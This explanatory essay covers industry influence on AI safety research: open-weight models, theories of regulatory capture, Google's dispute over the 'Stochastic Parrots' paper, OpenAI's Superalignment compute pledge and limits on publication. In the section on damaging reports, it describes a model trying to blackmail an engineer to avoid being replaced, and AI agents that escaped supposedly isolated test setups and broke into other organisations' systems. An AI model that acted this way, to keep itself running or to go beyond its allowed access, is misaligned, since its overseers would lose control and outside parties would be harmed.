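# Industry influence on AI safety research and the dispute over open-weight models

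## Open weights, regulatory capture and how to test a claim of self-interest

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm through misuse, unintended goals or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. The companies that build the most capable systems fund, staff and publish much of this research, and they also lobby on the laws that draw on it. Critics say this arrangement diverts attention from the harms of existing products and lends support to rules that would shut out competitors, especially developers who let anyone download their models for free. Defenders answer that the dangers are real and that most large AI firms have fought strict rules.

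Both camps make claims about motive, which are hard to check. Checking one takes some knowledge of what a model release gives away, what the companies sell, and what economists mean by regulatory capture.

### What a release gives away

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers and passes them through a long chain of arithmetic. In that arithmetic, it multiplies them by other numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of these. Training starts with random weights. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training process slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the prediction less wrong. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, which contain most of what the developer paid for.

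The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its replies. The developer can monitor traffic, block requests, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer knowing, and can train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), including examples that make it stop refusing dangerous requests. The training data and code may stay private, so calling these models "open source" often overstates what has been released.

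A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, because every copy is complete and works with no connection to the developer. Existing copies still run even if the developer deletes its download page or publishes a safer version. A licence can forbid some uses, and a court can enforce it against a company it can identify, but hardly against an anonymous user. Permanence also benefits researchers and customers, who keep their access whatever the developer later decides. A release that nobody can reverse still does little harm if the model adds little to what people can already do.

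### What the companies sell

Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, charge for subscriptions and metered use. A free open-weight model of nearly the same quality limits what they can charge, because any hosting firm can run it and sell access for little more than the cost of the computing. Closed-model developers therefore stand to gain from restrictions on open weights.

Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the processors that run both open-weight and closed models. Open weights widen their market, because a bank or university that can download a model has a reason to buy its own hardware. This also makes chip makers less dependent on a few large customers. Cloud companies can host open-weight models for a fee, but several also sell closed models or own stakes in the firms that make them, so their interest is mixed. Companies that build applications on other people's models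 benefit most clearly from open weights. If they have the weights, they don't have to worry that a supplier will raise its price, retire the model or launch a competing product.

Some firms belong to several of these groups at once. Others release weights for commercial reasons. For example, a company that makes its money from advertising can publish a model to reduce the value of a competitor's paid product. Since there are financial interests on every side of the dispute over open weights, showing that someone profits from a position is not enough to tell whether they argue for it honestly.

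### Capture and raising rivals' costs

People often say "regulatory capture" when they mean only that a company liked a law. The definition by Carpenter and Moss (2013), two Harvard scholars of regulation, is stricter. As quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, it requires that regulation, in its text or its enforcement, repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and that this come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A bad rule that the industry did nothing to produce is therefore not capture, and neither is a rule that companies lobbied for but that serves the public. People who accuse the "safety" camp of capture tend to forget that an industry can also meet both conditions by blocking a rule the public needs.

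Carpenter and Moss complained that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to prove the causal part. The other part is also difficult, because it requires a definition of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests basing that definition on statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from the statute's purpose. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The statutory test works well for an old agency with an old mandate, but it helps little where people are still arguing over what the first statute should contain, as in much of AI policy.

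*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the standard explanation of why a firm might want a rule that costs it money. A firm that tries to ruin a smaller competitor by selling below cost loses money immediately, and faster than the competitor does, in the hope of profits later. Raising the competitor's costs works better. It is profitable immediately and doesn't require large cash reserves. The competitor doesn't even have to go out of business, because with higher costs it sells less, which lets the other firm charge more. The paper's example of an inexpensive method is a mandatory product standard that the large firm already meets.

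Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, each of which sells until the price just covers the cost of its last unit (its marginal cost). The dominant firm serves whatever demand the fringe leaves over. When a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the fringe supplies less at any given price, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before for more. It profits if that price rise exceeds the rise in its own average cost, which happens when

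ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × s)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and s measure how strongly customers and fringe firms respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and s is 2. The right-hand side is then 2, so the rule is profitable for the dominant firm if it raises the fringe's costs by more than twice as much as the firm's own. This threshold is higher when customers are more sensitive to price. If they will buy at any price, ε is zero and the threshold falls to 1, so any rule that raises the fringe's costs more than the firm's own is profitable.

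Salop and Scheffman distinguished three effects that accusers usually treat as one: profit to the dominant firm, injury to its rivals, and loss to consumers. These effects don't always occur together. In an industry that is hard to enter, a rule that raises every firm's costs can also raise every firm's profits, so customers pay higher prices but no competitor is harmed.

A product standard could, for example, require every developer to be able to switch off all copies of its model. A closed developer can already do this, but an open-weight developer cannot, however much it spends.

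### A compliance bill of $10 million

Many regulatory burdens are less absolute and consist of costs for audits, reports and staff that are roughly the same whatever the firm's revenue. If a law costs each developer $10 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a firm that brings in $50 million and 0.02% for one that brings in $50 billion.

A fixed cost works differently from the mechanism in the formula. It does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so a small firm that stays in business has no new reason to sell less. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory dealt mainly with variable costs. A fixed cost instead reduces the number of firms. Salop and Scheffman allow for this, noting that a large enough rise in average costs drives some fringe firms out and keeps others from entering.

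Exempting developers with revenue under $500 million would reverse the law's competitive effect, even if its stated purpose, supporters and audits stayed the same. The small firm would pay nothing and the large one would still pay its $10 million, so the law would very slightly favour the challenger. However, a firm that grew past $500 million would suddenly owe 2% of its revenue.

Rules can also use a threshold based on spending instead of revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, describes rules that would apply to a developer once its total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, passed a set amount. These rules would cover a richly funded laboratory with few customers, which a revenue test would miss, and exempt a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model. The start-up would have no compliance costs, but it would still lose its supplier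 if the rules led the large developer behind that model to stop publishing weights.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and borrowed virtue

A company that wants a rule to hurt its rivals can seldom say so. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules pass anyway. When he joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His main example was the law that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for it because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it shut their legal competitors for a day.

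Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups, one to make the moral case in public and the other to supply money and political effort in private. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales but had no use for a ban on Sunday drinking, which many Baptists would also have welcomed. The commercial interest is therefore best looked for in a rule's particular clauses. Yandle lists some suspicious ones: a required technology where a required result would do, softer treatment for existing producers, and stricter standards for new ones. His main example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers (equipment that cleans the smoke) whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated, but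 miners of cleaner western coal did not.

Commentators soon applied the idea to AI. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists, and Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applied the theory to the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023. The analogy is partly fair, but it fits the opposite camp equally well. People who believe in open science and fear concentrated power campaign against limits on open weights, and chip makers and application companies profit if they win. Yandle's theory also doesn't require the Baptists to be insincere or wrong about alcohol.

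In ethics washing, by contrast, a company uses ethics or safety work to improve its image or avert regulation without changing its conduct, so the same firm is both bootlegger and Baptist. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes two forms of it. In the first, companies adopt techniques such as encryption or synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) to try to place their data handling outside existing privacy law. In the second, they use safety evaluations, alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) and, notably, open model releases to influence what regulators focus on. The paper shows how these practices can serve such ends, but does not show that they changed a law.

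Microsoft's role in Washington State's debate over facial recognition shows how hard it can be to judge a claim of regulatory capture. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* suggests that this was regulatory capture. According to the paper, the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium on the technology until strict conditions were met, Amazon tried to loosen the restrictions, and Microsoft proposed its own law while trying to rule out a ban. Microsoft's proposals, set out in December 2018, included documentation, independent testing and human review of important decisions. People can agree on this lobbying record and still disagree about whether it shows capture, because they disagree about which policy served the public interest. Someone who thinks a ban was right will see a company heading off real regulation, while someone who thinks testing and review were the better policy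 will see a company that asked for sensible rules and stood to gain from them.

### Motive, market power and risk

Arguments over open weights usually conflate three questions: whether the speaker's motive is commercial, whether the proposed rule would shift market power, and whether the danger is real. For example, a company that sells access to closed models might tell a legislature that open-weight models will soon help amateurs make a pathogen, and ask for the shut-down requirement described above.

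Internal emails and lobbying records might show why the company asked, but not how the law affects competition. Assessing that effect requires reading the clause and working out who can comply and at what cost, which doesn't depend on whether the company's managers are sincere. The claim about pathogens also has to be tested separately from motive, through trials in which people attempt the relevant steps with and without the model. These trials measure the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools.

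The most common mistake is to conclude that a fear is baseless because a company profits from it. The eastern coal producers wanted scrubbers for the money, but burning high-sulphur coal did pollute the air. The opposite mistake, treating a real danger as proof that a rule is good, is about as common. The scrubber law addressed a real danger but also forced expensive equipment on plants that burned low-sulphur coal. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) analyses a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this analysis, a badly designed minimum requirement can even lower overall safety, because the first company does less once the law requires the second to do more. Better-designed rules raised safety and could leave both companies better off. This last result is theoretical, but it gives an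 honest reason why a firm might ask for regulation.

Profit is also weak evidence of influence. In the early 1990s, court decisions and agency rules closed millions of acres of federal forest in the American north-west to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices rose sharply, and first-quarter earnings at Weyerhaeuser, which owned forests itself, were 81% higher than a year earlier. Yandle presents this as a bootlegger's success, and he has some grounds, since the company had hired biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. But its earnings would have risen just as much if it had hired nobody.

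Motive still matters when judging how far to trust a claim that outsiders cannot check. If a company says its unpublished tests reveal a danger, and that danger would justify a rule that benefits the company, readers have only the company's word and have good reason to discount it. That reason mostly disappears once independent researchers can repeat the tests.

A company's motive is easiest to judge when its interest conflicts with its stated concern. A developer that says it fears catastrophe, and backs a version of the rule that exempts its smaller rivals, has given up the advantage that critics accuse it of seeking. If it supports the principle but fights the exemption, critics have some evidence for their accusation. It also matters who else wants the rule. During the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* objected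 to the idea that every safety rule is capture, and pointed out that challengers to the largest firms were also asking for government intervention. This is only modest evidence, because a challenger may expect an exemption or hope to become an incumbent soon.

### Whether AI is unusually prone to capture

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society* in August 2025, makes the general case for suspicion. It argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, explores the harms and injustices that captured rules would probably create, and criticises a few proposed remedies. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises the paper's grounds: the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. It also cites surveys in which 62 to 79% of the public favour regulating AI, which by Yandle's reasoning is the kind of moral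 backing a commercial interest needs.

The mechanism is plausible. Dickinson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing from the economics of lobbying that a badly drafted technology rule brings large gains to a few firms and small losses to everyone else, so only those firms organise. Regulators who lack expertise also have to rely on the industry for it.

But a rule can be prone to capture without having been captured. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Moss and Carpenter, surveying later research, found that the evidence no longer supports the view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy their regulators, and that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". Metcalf's grounds are reasons to examine each AI rule closely, but they cannot replace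 that examination.

Complexity and concentrated power can help firms either secure rules that benefit them or prevent rules that would hurt them. Metcalf describes capture as the use of regulations for unjust enrichment, which fits a licence that shuts out newcomers but fits poorly where firms enrich themselves by preventing a rule. In interviews about US policy, 17 experts worried chiefly about absent rules, weak rules and rules that put some goals too far ahead of others. Powerful firms also disagree about open weights. A closed developer, a chip maker and a cloud company that does business in both open and closed models will press a legislature for different policies, and the argument from concentration doesn't predict which of them will win.

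Dickinson proposes passing fewer technology-specific laws and relying on general ones, such as those on fraud and negligence, which courts adapt case by case. Yandle offers some support, observing that industries cannot build cartels around judge-made law. This approach may work well for most harms from AI products, but it works poorly for the worst outcomes that critics of open weights describe. A lawsuit comes after the injury, the developer could not pay for a catastrophe, and a court cannot recall weights that have been released. Those who benefit from leaving the law unchanged also lobby.

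## What companies let their own researchers publish

AI companies employ many of the people who study the harms of AI, and a company that pays for a study can usually decide whether anyone outside reads it. Some of this control is ordinary, such as Google's checks of its scientists' papers for trade secrets before publication. But managers can also use such a review to stop a paper that makes a product look bad, and outsiders seldom learn the reason. A dispute at Google in late 2020 is an exception, because emails from both sides became public.

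### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's research team on AI ethics. In 2020 they and other Google researchers wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), examined whether language models had become too big. It included no new experiments and drew mainly on other people's research.

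Their first argument concerned the environmental harm of training large models. Between 2019 and 2021 the largest models grew from 340 million parameters to 1.57 trillion, and Google built the models at both ends of that range. The paper cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They added that the people most exposed to climate change often speak languages for which nobody builds such models.

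The second argument was that text collected from the internet over-represents young people, rich countries and some hateful views, and that developers were gathering far more of it than anyone could document. Third, the authors held that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, so competing for higher test scores drew effort away from other approaches. Finally, they argued that people read meaning into fluent text even when nobody meant anything by it. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The authors recommended smaller, well-documented datasets and more research that doesn't depend on ever larger models.

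Google had a commercial stake in the subject of the paper Timnit Gebru co-wrote. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) pointed out that BERT, one of the models the paper discussed, powered Google's search engine.

### The order to retract

Gebru described the internal review in an email that Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and sent it to more than 30 researchers. For two months the policy staff sent her nothing but requests for updates. Then she got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written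 them.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers then found that it "ignored too much relevant research", particularly newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.

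In his email, Dean acknowledges that someone at Google approved the paper for submission, and Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* cites a group of dissenting Google employees who said the same. So Google cleared the paper and senior managers then ordered its withdrawal, but the two accounts disagree about why.

Outsiders can partly check Dean's reason because MIT Technology Review obtained the draft. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it judged those efforts insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean made a stronger objection at a staff meeting in February 2021, when he criticized the paper for citing environmental data "off by close to a factor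 of a hundred" when better numbers existed. If he was right, Google had good reason to have the authors correct the estimate, but only a weak reason to order the paper withdrawn while refusing to let them talk to their critics.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left

According to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits of having a seat at the table*, Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, including being open about who had reviewed it and how. If Google refused, she would negotiate a date to leave. She also sent her email about the review to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the AI research division, and their allies. In it she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for acting on them.

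On 2 December 2020, Timnit Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she denied resigning, and Vice reported that her manager, Samy Bengio, knew of no resignation. Google reportedly considered her email unworthy of a manager. The dismissal is hard to read as simply a punishment for research, because the paper, the ultimatum and a complaint about race and sex discrimination all reached her superiors at nearly the same time. The order to retract is easier to interpret, since it came before both the ultimatum and the email.

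Google fired Mitchell eleven weeks later, on 19 February 2021, after locking her out of its systems for five weeks. She had used automated software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021). In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google cited "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents" and of other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (Bloomberg News, 2021) quotes her as saying that her team was "increasingly punished". The two explanations are compatible, because a company can enforce a genuine security rule more eagerly against a critic. Outsiders can't tell whether Google did so without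 knowing how it treated other employees who moved files.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021. Margaret Mitchell's lawyer said she had removed her name from the paper on Google's orders, and the list of authors includes the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### The "sensitive topics" review

By then there was evidence that Google's restrictions on research went beyond one paper. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), by Dave and Dastin, described an extra round of review that had started in June 2020, according to three employees. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on any of dozens of subjects, including China, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether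 Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

The report traced changes to three papers, and these changes are better evidence than anyone's account of a meeting. The draft of one paper, on recommendation systems like YouTube's, raised "concerns" that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and no longer mentions any Google product. A senior manager had told the authors to take great care to strike a positive tone, but not to hide from real challenges. In a second paper, on understanding foreign languages, company reviewers had the authors soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

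The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about the changes Google's lawyers had made. Dastin and Dave (2021) obtained his email and reported on it in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

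Google's answer is plausible but incomplete. If its own scientists wrote that a language model infringes copyright, that sentence could help someone suing the company, and engineers do misuse legal terms. But correcting a legal term doesn't require changing "dangers" to "risks", and legal exposure gives a company the most reason to delete a finding when the finding is true. The review changed the wording and removed the legal consequences, but it didn't suppress the main result. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) lists an article by Carlini about privacy in large language models that Google published on its own AI blog.

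Review can also discourage researchers from starting a paper. A scientist who expects 100 emails about a paper on YouTube may choose to study something else, leaving no draft for a journalist to compare with a published version. Bender feared such a "chilling effect", and she would not name her Google co-authors because they might suffer for it. She could speak because she had tenure. This kind of influence is probably the hardest to measure, and the evidence from the Google case includes testimony about it but no count of abandoned projects.

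Public pressure led to changes. According to MIT Technology Review, more than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter within days of Gebru's departure. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some outside scientists would no longer review the company's conference submissions. At the staff meeting in February, Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify it. Executives promised a questionnaire to sort papers by risk and said most would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says the company then updated the process to make it more consistent and transparent. A more predictable process helps authors, but Google still decides which papers they can publish.

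### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company can also prevent an unwelcome result by withholding the resources researchers need to produce it. AI experiments require large amounts of computing power, which the company's managers ration.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast scale, so it needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

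Ten months later both leaders resigned, first Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and then Jan Leike. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

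The wording of the promise makes a breach harder to prove than the headlines suggested. OpenAI pledged the computing power to a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the Superalignment team could count. It also measured the 20% against what it had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge stays at 20 units over four years even if the company later secures another 900, which would reduce the promised share to 2% of the total. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect equal yearly portions or most of it in the fourth year. Since the team lasted less than one year, OpenAI could have given it very little computing power and still claimed to be on schedule.

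When senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI restated it more loosely. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) describes a promise of 20% of computing resources for "safety-related research" over multiple years. Such research could include testing products before release, which OpenAI would have to do anyway.

None of this shows that the company wanted to suppress a particular finding. The team did publish, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes Leike on a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities", and both sides of such a dispute can be sincere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work should rely more on rigorous testing of the models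 then in development. OpenAI also said it had merged the researchers into its wider research division so they would not work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but thought critics had good reason for doubt. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) had left by August 2024.

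### What departing staff could say

People who leave a company are normally the best source on what it refused to fund or publish, but OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that the agreements barred them from criticising the company, and even from admitting that the clause existed. Anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it could lose equity they had already earned. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, partly because they feared this.

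After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but that is little evidence of the clause's effect, because a threat that keeps everyone quiet never has to be carried out. US senators wrote to OpenAI asking it to confirm that it would not enforce such agreements, and Senator Grassley (2024) demanded records of how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. OpenAI told the lawmakers that it would not enforce non-disparagement terms unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Accounts from former OpenAI staff have been easier to find since then, so a rise in criticism after mid-2024 doesn't by itself mean that the company's behaviour got worse.

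### Tighter rules in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing interviews with seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made publication harder. The laboratory now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former researchers said managers were most reluctant to publish results that rivals could use or that made Gemini, Google's own model, look worse than its competitors. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than other models. Google DeepMind said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the laboratory denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

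The embargo has an obvious commercial explanation. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI built its products on it. The six-month delay also applies to flattering results. It still harms safety, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time outsiders read about its faults. The allegation that a comparison was blocked is much more serious, but only one person's account supports it.

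Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

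Kwon's argument gives a company a reason to do more than publish, but it doesn't explain why bad news should have to wait for a solution. A government can use a forecast of job losses whether or not OpenAI has a remedy. Still, a general reluctance to publish bad news is hard to demonstrate. In Google's case, reporters could compare a draft with the published paper, but in OpenAI's they relied on the impressions of people who had left or were unhappy.

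### Reports that damage the company

Companies also publish a good deal that embarrasses them. They usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and what went wrong. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in a fictional office scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

The disclosures of 2026 were more damaging to the companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Within two weeks, outside experts were arguing that the models might have reached a level of danger that required special measures under OpenAI's own policies (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). OpenAI nevertheless published a technical report in August. METR, an independent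 organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. These reports are strong evidence that AI companies do not suppress everything that hurts them.

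The unfavorable results a company publishes are weak evidence about what it leaves unpublished. Suppose two companies each run 20 internal studies, and two turn out badly at the first company and ten at the second. If each company publishes two of its bad results, their public records look the same. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how many studies each company had started, and system cards and incident reports don't include that number.

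OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. But outsiders would not otherwise know about an internal study showing that a chatbot harms some of its users. A report that a model is dangerously capable can also partly serve as advertising, while a finding that it breaks copyright law or scores below a rival is unlikely to.

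Medicine faced the same problem with drug companies that published their successful trials and withheld the others. Regulators and leading journals responded by requiring sponsors to register many trials before they begin, so that others can see when results are missing. A register of company AI studies would have exposed a blocked comparison between Gemini and its rivals, if there was one. It would have helped less with the Superalignment team's more ambitious experiments, which never started because the team didn't get the chips.

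## Company money, computing power and model access in outside research

University researchers do not need a company's permission to publish, but many rely on companies for grants, computing power or access to the models they study. So do the non-profit organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. A company can refuse any of this support to someone whose work it dislikes. Several studies have counted such ties, but it is much harder to show that a tie changed what somebody found or chose to study.

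### The Grey Hoodie study

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the tobacco companies took out full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also founded a research council, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

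Much of this was good research, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, and they sought out work linking lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. The industry could influence the field without falsifying results, by choosing which questions to fund. The grants also made the industry look public-spirited. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

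Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology money could have similar effects even if nobody intends them, and they don't claim to prove intent. The tobacco companies' motives became known only when lawsuits forced the release of their internal documents, and no lawsuit has forced a similar release about technology companies' university grants. Their closest evidence of intent is the account of a former employee in Google's policy and public relations department, who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy.

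To find out how common the funding was, they looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. If a website gave too little information, they recorded the professor as unknown. They counted anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020 as an ethics author. A broader count added professors who had ever worked for one of the companies or received graduate funding from one.

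| Professors | Direct company funding (yes / no / unknown) | Any financial link (yes / no / unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 / 72 / 118 | 125 / 23 / 119 |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 / 35 / 52 | 75 / 10 / 50 |
| Ethics authors (49) | 19 / 14 / 16 | 32 / 1 / 16 |

Among those whose funding was known, 52% of all the professors and 58% of the ethics authors had received direct funding. The rate among AI professors in general was also 58%, so the companies seem to have funded AI research broadly, with no visible preference for people who write about ethics. The true share for ethics authors could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 with unknown funding had company money, to 71%, if all of them did.

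The broader count covers 97% of ethics authors, but a single internship decades ago is enough to qualify. It would include Mohamed Abdalla, who disclosed that he had once been an intern at Google.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several weaknesses in their tobacco comparison. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to link a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy. A medical researcher can also buy cigarettes and study them, whereas studying a company's private system often requires its permission, so refusing all contact may mean abandoning the research. They say they chose tobacco partly because it provokes distrust, after colleagues had insisted that peer review was protection enough. The comparison works well as a warning, but it provides little evidence of how far technology money has affected AI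 research. Google has also cited funding as a reason to distrust research, dismissing a critical report on its academic funding because Oracle, a competitor, had paid the group that wrote it.

### Counting papers, people and computing power

Four rich universities do not represent the whole field. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share written only by company researchers stayed flat, while the share written jointly by company and university researchers grew by 3.6 percentage points a year. In 15 to 20% of the purely academic papers, the researchers thanked a company in the acknowledgements. Only three of all the papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The largest of the conferences,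 NeurIPS, began requiring authors to disclose their funding in 2020.

Hagendorff and Meding also tested whether company authors neglect social questions by searching papers for terms such as "privacy", "security", "accountab" and "ethic". The difference between company and university papers was about 3 percentage points and barely significant, so they concluded that academia is not ethically superior. A word search is weak support for this conclusion because it counts a paper on faster encryption the same as one showing that a bank's software discriminates.

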